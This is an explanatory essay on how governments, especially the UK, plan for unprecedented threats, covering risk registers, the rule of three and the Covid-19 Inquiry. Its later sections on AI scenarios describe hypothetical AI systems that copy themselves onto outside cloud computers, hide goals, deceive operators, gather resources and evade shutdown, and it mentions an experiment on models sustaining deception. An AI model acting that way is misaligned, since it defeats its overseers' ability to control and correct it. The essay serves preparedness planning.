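# How governments prepare for threats that have never happened

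## Why threats without precedent are hard to plan for

Governments plan for most emergencies from experience. Rivers flood, trains crash and influenza returns every winter, so officials can count past events, measure the damage and decide how much to spend on protection. An unprecedented threat is a possible event that has never occurred at the scale feared, so officials have no comparable events to count. Examples include a smallpox attack on several cities at once and the loss of human control over an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments still have to choose countermeasures, meaning anything they prepare in advance to prevent such an event or limit its harm, such as a vaccine stock, a law or a response team.

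### Risk as likelihood times impact

Risk analysts usually define the risk of an event as its likelihood multiplied by its impact. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) traces this formula to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do £500 million of damage, it costs £5 million a year on average, and a flood wall that prevents the damage is worth building if it costs less than £5 million a year.

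The formula works for pandemic influenza. A flu pandemic begins when a new strain appears to which few people are immune. The twentieth century had three, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which gives a chance of 3% a year. The Department of Health's *Pandemic Influenza* (2024) was the flu entry in the UK's National Risk Assessment of 2016, a confidential list of possible emergencies that later became public. It put the chance of a pandemic milder than the worst case at roughly three in one hundred years, or 15% in any five. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), the equivalent entry from 2019, also counted the mild pandemic of 2009 and put the chance at 3–4% a year.

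The impact estimate in the 2019 entry is 820,000 deaths before any countermeasure takes effect, based on half of 65.6 million people falling ill and 2.5% of those dying. Only the 1918 pandemic was about that lethal, so the department put the yearly chance of this severe version at 1–2%. Multiplying the deaths by the yearly chance gives an average of 8,200 to 16,400 deaths a year, which a health ministry can compare with the toll of other diseases.

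The count of past pandemics is less certain than it looks, because it depends on what qualifies as a pandemic. SPI-M (2018), the modelling group that advised the UK government on pandemic flu, counted three "significant" pandemics in the twentieth century and set the 2009 pandemic apart as much milder. The Department of Health's *Scientific Summary of Pandemic Influenza and its Mitigation* (2011) cites a proposed list of 13 flu pandemics in 500 years, or 2.6% a year. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of the current pandemic strategy, counts six major pandemics of all kinds since the start of the twentieth century, or nearly 5% a year. Coburn (2018), a catastrophe modeller, put the yearly chance of a significant pandemic at 1 in 13, or almost 8%.

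Three pandemics in a century are also too few to estimate the annual rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to almost 9%. Still, the published estimates are within a factor of about three of one another, and a government that would stock antiviral drugs if the annual risk were 3% would probably also stock them if it were 5%.

### When the count is zero

If planners base an event's likelihood on how often it has happened and multiply that by its impact, an event that has never happened gets a risk of zero, however severe it would be. Few people would accept that answer for a smallpox attack. Statisticians have a better method, called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends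 it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

The derivation is short. Suppose the event has probability p in any year. The chance of a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which so long a quiet run would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

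Nuclear weapons have existed for roughly 80 years without a nuclear war between two states that have them. Eighty years without an event gives an upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75% a year (3.68% without the approximation). A yearly chance of 3.75% adds up to about 32% over a decade, and it is higher than the 3% estimate for pandemic flu, which has happened. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without an event.

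In the UK's 2016 assessment, the Department of Health considered a flu pandemic with a fatality rate above 10%, because bird flu had killed around half of the people known to have caught it in some outbreaks. No such pandemic appears in the recent historical record, and the department concluded that the likelihood was "no more than 1 in 200" over five years, or at most 0.1% a year. Even five centuries of good records without such a pandemic would only support an upper bound of 0.6% a year. The department's figure may well be right, but it has to rest mostly on judgement about influenza rather than on the absence of past cases.

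A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. If none of ten different catastrophes has happened in 80 years, each gets a bound of 3.75%, and adding the bounds gives a 37.5% chance that at least one happens next year. But applying the same rule to the whole list gives only 3.75%, because none of the ten happened in those 80 years.

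In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst starts with a prior (a statement of which annual probabilities are credible before looking at the record) and then updates it. They warn against priors meant to represent complete ignorance, since different ones can lead to conflicting recommendations. After 80 years without an event, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.2% a year, and another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6%. They advise analysts to use all the available information and be "candid" rather than "conservative". For an unprecedented threat, though, that information is mostly expert opinion, and experts may disagree.

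There is a more basic problem. The rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the method states. New technology breaks the second condition. For most of the past 80 years nobody could have engineered a pandemic virus, so those years are not trials at all, any more than the eighteenth century is evidence about plane crashes. If the ability has existed for ten years, the bound is about 26% a year. For a kind of AI system that has existed for one year, it is 95%, which is to say that the record is no help. (The approximation 3/n breaks down for such short runs; these figures come from the full equation.)

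Attackers also adapt. They learn from each other's failures, can be inspired to imitate a success, and can switch weapons in response to a new defence. Storms don't adapt, which is one reason why past counts are a more reliable guide to future storms than to future attacks. The UK government now holds that advances in technology and geopolitical tensions are raising the risk of a pandemic with an unnatural origin. If so, an estimate based on how often such events happened in the past will be too low, and we can't work out by how much from the count alone.

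### Never, smaller or long ago

The main unprecedented threat considered here is a catastrophe in which people lose control of an advanced AI system. Lohn notes that existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events to draw on. Some related evidence exists, such as an experiment that suggests AI models keep up a deception about 85% of the time, but that experiment measured only one behaviour in a test. Experts still do not know when a model would begin to deceive people outside the laboratory, or how society would respond.

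Other events have occurred only at a smaller scale. H7N9, a bird flu virus, infected more than 1,500 people in China between 2013 and December 2017, mostly through poultry, without setting off a pandemic. About 39% of the known patients died, but the Department of Health and Social Care thought the true rate was lower because many infections went unreported. A planner has to extrapolate from these cases whether the virus would start spreading easily between people and whether it would still be as deadly if it did. The department knew of no past pandemic as lethal as 39%, so it wrote a variation with a fatality rate of 10%, which would kill 3.28 million people in the UK. The small outbreak showed that something worse than 1918 was conceivable, but the 10% figure did not come from it.

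An event can also have happened at full scale, but too long ago to be a good guide. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK, and it is the only case in the modern count that resembles the official worst case. In lecture slides, Whitty (2018), then chief scientific adviser at the UK health department, argued that better nutrition, housing, water and heating have since made richer societies less vulnerable to epidemics. Doctors now also have antibiotics. These changes suggest that the same virus would kill a smaller share of the people it infected today. But air travel would spread it around the world faster, and the UK government cites evidence that pandemics have become more likely over the past century. Planning based on 1918 may therefore overstate the impact of a future pandemic and understate its likelihood. Even the basic facts about 1918 are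 uncertain. SPI-M thought that the wave of early 1919 might have been a separate pandemic caused by a different virus.

A threat can belong to more than one of these groups. Smallpox killed people for centuries before it was eradicated in the late 1970s, so planners know a great deal about how the disease affected past populations. But nobody has used it in a mass attack in modern times, so they have no first-hand knowledge of one.

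### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn separates two sources of uncertainty with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. How likely is a star on the next roll? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer. But if the question is how much the evidence positively supports a star, the answer is 1/6, since you know of only one such face. And if the question is how far a star remains possible, the answer is 4/6, since only two faces rule it out. Part of this uncertainty is randomness: nobody knows which face will land upwards. The rest is ignorance about what is on the faces. (Risk analysts call the two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

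Someone betting on a single roll can still use 1/3 as the probability. The difference between ignorance and randomness matters if they could turn the die over before betting, because research can reduce ignorance but can't make a fair roll predictable. Whether a flu pandemic starts in a given year is mostly random, and the UK's 2019 entry records "high" confidence in its likelihood. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates with AI, and that a single probability hides how much of it rests on evidence.

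Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the range of possible outcomes. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group and a worried group differed 250-fold on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The range of outcomes can be just as uncertain in a field with a long record. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2023), a 2012 report by outside experts, cites the great Japanese earthquake of 2011, which was stronger than scientists had thought possible on that part of the fault. The panel urged officials not to present such probabilities as known.

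The panel also observed that likelihood and impact require different kinds of analysis, and that impact is often easier to analyze. Most people can work out what a stolen wallet would cost them, but few could estimate the chance of the theft. Similarly, a planner can estimate how many hospital beds, vaccine doses and graves a smallpox attack would require and still have no idea whether its yearly chance is one in fifty or one in a million. The planner then has only one of the two factors the formula needs.

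Governments also get few chances to find and correct mistakes in plans for unprecedented threats. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, and a hospital finds out every year whether its winter plan works. A plan for an event with a 3% yearly chance is tested about once every 33 years, and a plan for an unprecedented threat may never be tested. If a government buys smallpox vaccine and no attack comes, it can't tell from that alone whether the vaccine deterred attackers, whether it would have failed but nobody tried, or whether there were never any attackers.

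Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, also argue that governments have not yet had a "sharp lesson" in the need to prepare for unprecedented risks. The Government Office for Science warned that an organisation may write its plan, consider the problem solved and be surprised years later. It recommended regular exercises and the study of near misses, which are the closest available substitute for feedback from real events. Without such feedback, people can become confident in their plans on little evidence. In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic, but Hallett (2024) found in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

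### Where planning by scenario came from

Planners who have no past cases to count can still write a scenario, a structured account of how an event or a future could unfold, meant for planning rather than prediction. The practice grew out of preparation for nuclear war. In the 1950s and 1960s, American analysts, most famously Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, worked out step by step how such a war could begin and what would be left afterwards. Civil defence officials staged such scenarios in Operation Alert, a yearly drill held from 1954 to 1961, in which people in dozens of cities took shelter from imaginary bombers. Cultural Anthropology's *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, an overview of a 2008 article by the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff, traces the spread of these exercises from the military and civil defence agencies to other parts of the US government.

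In the 1990s American officials began to treat infectious disease as a matter of national security and to use scenario exercises in biodefence. The best known was Dark Winter, a 2001 tabletop exercise about a smallpox attack. Lakoff argues that such exercises served to "authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events", because participants could use the experience in place of the missing historical record. He also argues that as planners turned to single dramatic events, they lost sight of poverty, bad housing and poor access to health care. Yet Whitty credits better housing, among other things, with protecting richer countries from epidemics. Governments have most recently applied scenarios to AI. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from systems that escape effective control to a technology that disappoints its investors.

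## How a threat gets onto the official list

The UK government plans for emergencies from a risk register, an official list of risks ranked by likelihood and impact. Government departments and local emergency planners work from the classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version, the National Risk Register, first came out in 2008. Being listed gives a threat a department in charge and an agreed description that planners can work from, both of which it might otherwise lack.

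### Who proposes a risk

The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how the UK government assessed risks at the time. Each department looked for dangers in its own field. For each one it found, it wrote a scenario after consulting scientists, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that ran the assessment, had independent experts challenge the scenario, then returned it to the department. The department recorded the likelihood and impact in a template, and its chief scientific adviser reviewed the result. The government's chief scientific adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers then approved the full set of risks. The 2019 assessment contained about 130.

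The department that proposed a risk usually had to prepare for it as well, so proposing a new one meant extra work. The secretariat acted as a referee but had no power to audit departments' plans. A threat that didn't clearly belong to one department might have nobody to propose it. For example, loss of control of an AI system could concern the ministries for technology, defence and home affairs, and it isn't obvious which of them would write the scenario.

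### How far ahead, and how unlikely

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious risks such as terrorism. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives the same horizons and explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the assessment leaves out emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon or below a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year. That horizon is now out of date for most risks. The paper cites works from 2018 and 2021, and two years was the rule when the Lords committee reported.

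Until 2019, Hallett records, the government ran two separate assessments. One looked five years ahead at domestic emergencies, and the other looked 20 years ahead at wider threats to national security. The government then merged them into one that looked only two years ahead. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, urged ministers to extend this "well beyond two years", and a five-year horizon is only a small step in that direction.

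A short horizon does little harm when the yearly chance of an event is steady, as with river floods, but it matters more for new technology. Suppose nobody can build a certain weapon today, but there is a 10% chance that someone will build and use it between five and ten years from now. Its likelihood over a five-year horizon is zero, so it gets onto the list only once the danger is close. By then, there may be too little time to develop some countermeasures, such as a new vaccine.

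The minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 is harder to confirm. Hallett reports that, before the pandemic, a scenario had to meet a threshold of likelihood, but the 2025 register's account of the method doesn't include the figure. The only entry threshold it describes is that a risk must do substantial harm at a national level. Departments do discard "highly unlikely variations" when they write their scenarios, which in effect sets a minimum likelihood, but the register doesn't give a number for it. The 1 in 100,000 figure may still appear in classified guidance.

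### How the scoring works

Departments score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards they estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and express the result as a percentage. The impact score combines seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services and the economy. The UK Government's 2025 register gives these bands for likelihood, deaths and economic cost:

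| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

These bands separate ordinary emergencies well but catastrophes badly. An accident that kills 1,001 people and a flu pandemic that kills 820,000 both score 5 for deaths. The lowest likelihood score covers any chance below 0.2% over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, so a threat with a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 gets the same score as one with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The likelihood of an attack is also hard to score because "remote chance", the lowest phrase in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, covers everything from 0 to 5%, which spans three of the five likelihood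 scores.

Multiplying a risk's scores for likelihood and deaths can produce a misleading ranking. For example, a hypothetical risk with a 4% chance of killing 150 people within five years scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, giving a product of 9. Another, with a 0.1% chance of killing 800,000 people in the same period, scores 1 and 5, giving a product of 5. The first risk ranks higher, although it would cause an average of six deaths and the second an average of 800.

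The House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, had told the committee that the UK was probably ill prepared for such risks and for those whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The government has since narrowed the steps on its likelihood scale from tenfold to fivefold, but this doesn't help with risks that fall below the lowest step.

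The public register also gives little information about attacks, because the government groups its most sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. A smallpox attack would presumably count as one of the "larger scale CBRN attacks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which have the highest impact score. Readers can't tell from a group's average how likely any one kind of attack is.

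### One worst case for each risk

The scores describe a single version of each risk, the challenging but plausible one that UK planners call the reasonable worst case. The Lords committee described the choice of version as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. The choice also affects the likelihood score, because more severe versions are usually rarer.

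Using one scenario saves work, since a town that can cope with a severe flood can usually cope with a mild one. It is less safe when versions of a risk differ in kind. A disease that spreads through the air and one that spreads by touch need different countermeasures, even if they would kill equally many people. Readers may also mistake the scenario for a forecast, a concern that Dame Deirdre Hine raised in her 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu and that Hallett shared.

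### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The pandemic that began in 2020 was a severe test of the UK's method. Hallett found five flaws in how the country had assessed its risks:

1. Planners relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic flu, and on its likelihood.
2. They prepared to cope with the disease instead of stopping its spread, and so treated mass illness and death as inevitable.
3. They paid too little attention to the way one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response.
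4. They neglected long-term risks such as poor health and poverty, and the people whom these made vulnerable.
5. They did not connect the assessment closely enough to a strategy, so they failed to focus on the technology, skills and equipment that the country would need.

The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each contained two worst cases for infectious disease in humans. One was pandemic flu and the other was a new disease other than flu. Hallett compares their assumptions (casualties are people who are harmed but survive):

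| Assessment | Flu: deaths | Flu: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the estimated death toll for flu was 4,100 times the estimate for any other new disease. The health department based the lower estimate only on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. It did this even though the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had called an outbreak of a new disease "likely" in 2013 and said that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Hallett considers the reliance on SARS a significant error, because it implied to planners that a new disease other than flu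 would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

The two death tolls also rest on different assumptions about countermeasures. The flu scenario's toll of 820,000 left out the government's response, because officials thought its effect too difficult to predict. The other scenario's toll of 200 assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the difference between the tolls therefore came from these assumptions and not from the diseases.

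Neither scenario described an outbreak like Covid-19. The flu scenario gave planners no reason to prepare for mass contact tracing, because it assumed that half the population would fall ill whatever anyone did. The other scenario required a tracing system, but only for an outbreak with about 2,000 casualties. Neither required a system that could trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people, and the UK did not have one in 2020.

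Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received only interim ones from two public health agencies, one of them marked as an internal document. Hallett was not satisfied that even this national plan, for a small outbreak, had ever existed.

The assessments also left out the harm countermeasures can do. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic diseases noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that such measures still had no full risk assessment. Officials can't compare a lockdown with the alternatives before a crisis if they have never estimated the harm it would do. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the secretariat in July 2019 that its method did not capture the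 links between risks well enough. The secretariat's director agreed to look into it, but the pandemic began before that happened.

### One scenario or several

That director, Katharine Hammond, defended using few scenarios in her evidence to the Inquiry. She argued that no government can plan for everything, and that the UK's system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

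This argument is reasonable for the list as a whole, since three scenarios for each of 130 risks would have meant writing, challenging and signing off 390 scenarios. It is much weaker for pandemics, which the government had ranked as its most serious civil emergency risk since 2005. One more scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as easily as flu, would have exposed the gap.

The government argues in its 2025 register that a new disease that spreads through the air is likely to have much in common with flu, so a flu plan should be useful against it. That is true of hospital beds and protective equipment. But the flu plan did not include a serious attempt to stop the disease from spreading, which is where the two scenarios differed most.

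Hallett disagreed with witnesses who told the Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. The missing scenario is easier to name after the event, and Hallett accepts that no government can foresee everything. But a wider set of scenarios can be useful without including the exact disease, as long as it makes planners ask what they would do if their main assumptions were wrong.

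The Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view before the Inquiry began. In January 2021 the government asked it to review the assessment method, and it consulted more than 130 people and organisations. *Building resilience*, the published version of the review, recommends using a range of scenarios and putting less emphasis on likelihood. It also proposes a more radical alternative, replacing likelihood with preparedness. Planners would plot the impact of each risk against how ready the country was for it, and begin with severe risks for which it was unprepared. A risk would move across this chart as preparations improved. On the existing chart, better preparation for a flood or a solar storm does not move it along the likelihood axis.

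Hallett agreed that likelihood should count for less, as did Vallance and his predecessor, Sir Mark Walport. But a government can't prepare fully for every possible threat. The Academy's alternative would consider any risk with a likelihood above zero, so an asteroid strike could rank beside a pandemic. The Academy accepts that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for emergencies in which responders can't expand their capabilities quickly. Its advice is strongest where estimates of likelihood are little more than guesses.

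### What had changed by 2026

The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in its next assessment, in 2022, which contained more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. In July 2024 the prime minister set up a single committee of ministers to oversee resilience, as the UK Government reported to the Inquiry. Departments can now reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes, rather than on a two-year cycle. They can also add a second scenario if it would have a very different impact or need very different plans.

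The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. According to the accompanying guide, the pandemic entry now covers "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The entry has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years.

Planners can no longer take the register to mean that only flu causes pandemics. But the new worst case still assumes that up to 50% of the population falls ill, the same share as in the 2014 flu scenario. The guide warns that the true share could be higher or lower. Likelihood also remains one of the chart's two axes, despite the Academy's advice.

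Several of the other changes followed real incidents. The government added an entry for "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and one for cyber attacks on water systems after reports of such attacks. It also revised its scenario for a national power cut after the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. Learning from incidents favours threats that have already occurred somewhere. To get an unprecedented threat onto the list, a department must be willing to argue for it without such an example.

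### AI as a chronic risk

AI has no entry of its own among the 89 risks in the 2025 register. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, national security or people's way of life. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them separately, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

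The government treats widespread, long-lasting problems separately from acute risks because scores for likelihood and impact work less well for such problems. Many concerns about AI are widespread and long-lasting. The 2025 register mentions an increase in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which would begin on a particular day. It also notes that AI has acute effects.

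Loss of control could be such an acute event. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who would detect this, which agency is responsible and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown. An entry in the register would give a department the task of answering those questions in advance. Without one, loss of control has no official worst case, no scores and no published list of what a response would require.

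The UK Government's 2026 guide partly closes this gap. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could make acute ones worse. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. This works when AI helps a human attacker, because the list already has entries for cyber and biological attacks. But it has no entry to amend for an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone, including its developer.

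Mengesha and colleagues attribute AI's absence from the list to the short time horizon, the minimum likelihood and AI's classification as a chronic risk. But they also cite forecasts that put the likelihood of severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000. If those forecasts are right, AI would meet the minimum they describe, and its classification is probably the greater obstacle. They conclude that the UK's only current route to preparing for an AI emergency is the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate review of what the government could do in a crisis.

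Reclassifying AI would not solve everything. The register's method for accidents depends on data and models, which are scarce for loss of control. Its method for attacks starts from the intentions of human enemies. An AI system that evades its operators fits neither method well, and officials would have to choose one before they knew whether to assess the risk over two years or five. A poor scenario could also do harm. The register had an entry for new diseases throughout the 2010s, but its figure of 200 deaths gave planners a reason not to worry.

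### The American route

In the United States, Congress decided which threats to list. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of that year's defence bill, required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. The act lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and threats from emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered the same six threats, with AI as the emerging technology.

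Geologists can use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, although none of these volcanoes has erupted in modern times. Researchers have no such record for AI, and RAND could not put a number on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Its assessment instead describes ways AI could cause one, for example by making nuclear war or pandemics more likely or by leaving people without control over their own future.

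AI could stay in the American assessment without a number because the act calls for separate estimates of likelihood and harm only where they are feasible and credible. The UK's chart cannot show a risk without a likelihood score. But the American list is much shorter, and the act requires a new assessment only every ten years, whereas a British department can revise an entry as soon as it has new evidence.

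## How scenarios are written and what their authors decide

The UK's risk register has no entry for AI, but the government has official scenarios for it. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, and it published an updated set in June 2026. GO-Science has explained how it chose them, so we can see how much of a scenario its authors decide.

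### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses a version of morphological analysis, in which planners list the factors that could vary, give each one a few possible outcomes and look for combinations that could occur together. Researchers and workshop participants identified 27 uncertain factors, which GO-Science grouped into five: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. GO-Science then gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes. For capability, one outcome is AI that only responds to requests under human oversight, and the other is AI that improves itself and can set its own goals. With two outcomes for each of the five factors, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

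To narrow down the 32 combinations, GO-Science compared each extreme with the extremes of the other factors, which makes 40 pairs, and looked for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. Each pair fixes two factors and leaves the other three free, so rejecting it eliminates 2³ = 8 combinations. GO-Science was left with 13 combinations. Rejecting four pairs is enough to produce that number if they overlap in the right way. Experts then voted to choose five combinations that were sufficiently diverse and interesting, and GO-Science turned each into a narrative.

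A single mistaken rejection can therefore remove a quarter of the possible futures, and someone who reads only the finished scenarios won't notice. The UK's 2019 risk assessment had a similar gap. A disease can be flu or not, and contained or not, which makes four combinations. The assessment covered two of them, and Covid-19 belonged to one of the other two. Planners might have rejected that combination as implausible even if they had listed all four.

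### The 2026 update

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but has six factors, because reviewers objected that the original set combined the use of AI with its effect on jobs. If one factor covers both, it is hard to write a scenario in which nearly everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs. The new set scores each factor from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
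|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them from 2029. Progress continues in all five. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI much more capable than in 2026.

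People lose control of AI in two of the scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading system acquires hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. Its operators let it run critical systems without noticing these goals, partly because it deceives them and partly because they are in an arms race with China. In Open Frontier, AI is much less capable, but anyone can download and modify it. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown. A government that prepared only for Take-Off would watch a few American developers and could miss a rogue system that came from a freely downloaded model.

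Some combinations are also missing from the table. AI reaches the highest capability only in Take-Off, where security is at its lowest and adoption is high. The 2023 set was broader in this respect, with two scenarios that scored 5 for capability, one with a 4 for safety and the other with a 2 for use. GO-Science acknowledges that adoption of highly capable AI could be low, for example because of legal barriers, but no scenario in the new set describes this. An official who used only the 2026 scenarios might conclude that very rapid progress always ends in loss of control.

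### Leaving out likelihoods and UK policy

GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that, unlike risk, uncertainty of this kind can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. That seems too strong, since research can reduce ignorance about AI even if it can't eliminate it. But omitting the estimates has the practical advantage that officials can't ignore a scenario just because someone has given it a low probability.

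Officials need some view of how likely a scenario is when they decide how to spend money. Suppose a £1 billion system for shutting down data centres would prevent £20 billion of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in the other scenarios. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. The obvious default, giving all five scenarios equal weight, makes that chance depend on how many scenarios of each kind GO-Science wrote. Slow progress gets 40% and a take-off gets 20%, only because there are two slow scenarios and one fast one. If GO-Science had added a second take-off scenario, the weight on a take-off would have risen to a third without any new evidence about AI.

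GO-Science's conclusions also imply that some scenarios are more likely than others. GO-Science expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. It therefore seems to consider Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, though readers have to infer this.

The scenarios also assume that the UK government introduces no new policies, which makes them easier to use for testing. Officials can add a policy, such as an AI law, and ask what would change. A scenario that already included a successful AI law would assume that the law works, which is what officials want to find out. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises several exercises of this kind that GO-Science suggests. In one, called backcasting, a department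 picks the future it wants and works back to the steps that would lead there.

However, GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The assumption also made the 2023 scenarios pessimistic. Most of the experts it consulted thought managing the risks would require new policies, so GO-Science left out largely benign scenarios. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 for better balance. In that scenario, dangerous incidents lead the EU and the Five Eyes countries to agree on safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it presumably took part, which suggests that the rule against including UK policy is hard to follow consistently.

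*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that forecasters estimate how AI would develop under different policies. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Telling officials that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Estimates for each policy would be more useful for choosing between them, but RAND considers the existing methods for making such estimates immature.

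### A single detailed story

In April 2025, a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027, which follows one course of events in detail. AI companies automate their own research, and AI quickly surpasses human abilities. What happens next depends on whether the AI shares human goals. If it doesn't, it could move against humans as early as 2030, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team. If it does, power ends up with a small group of technology executives and members of the US government.

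Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues report a similar argument from supporters of such scenarios, who think the detail forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. They are right about the arithmetic. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 12% chance of happening (0.9²⁰).

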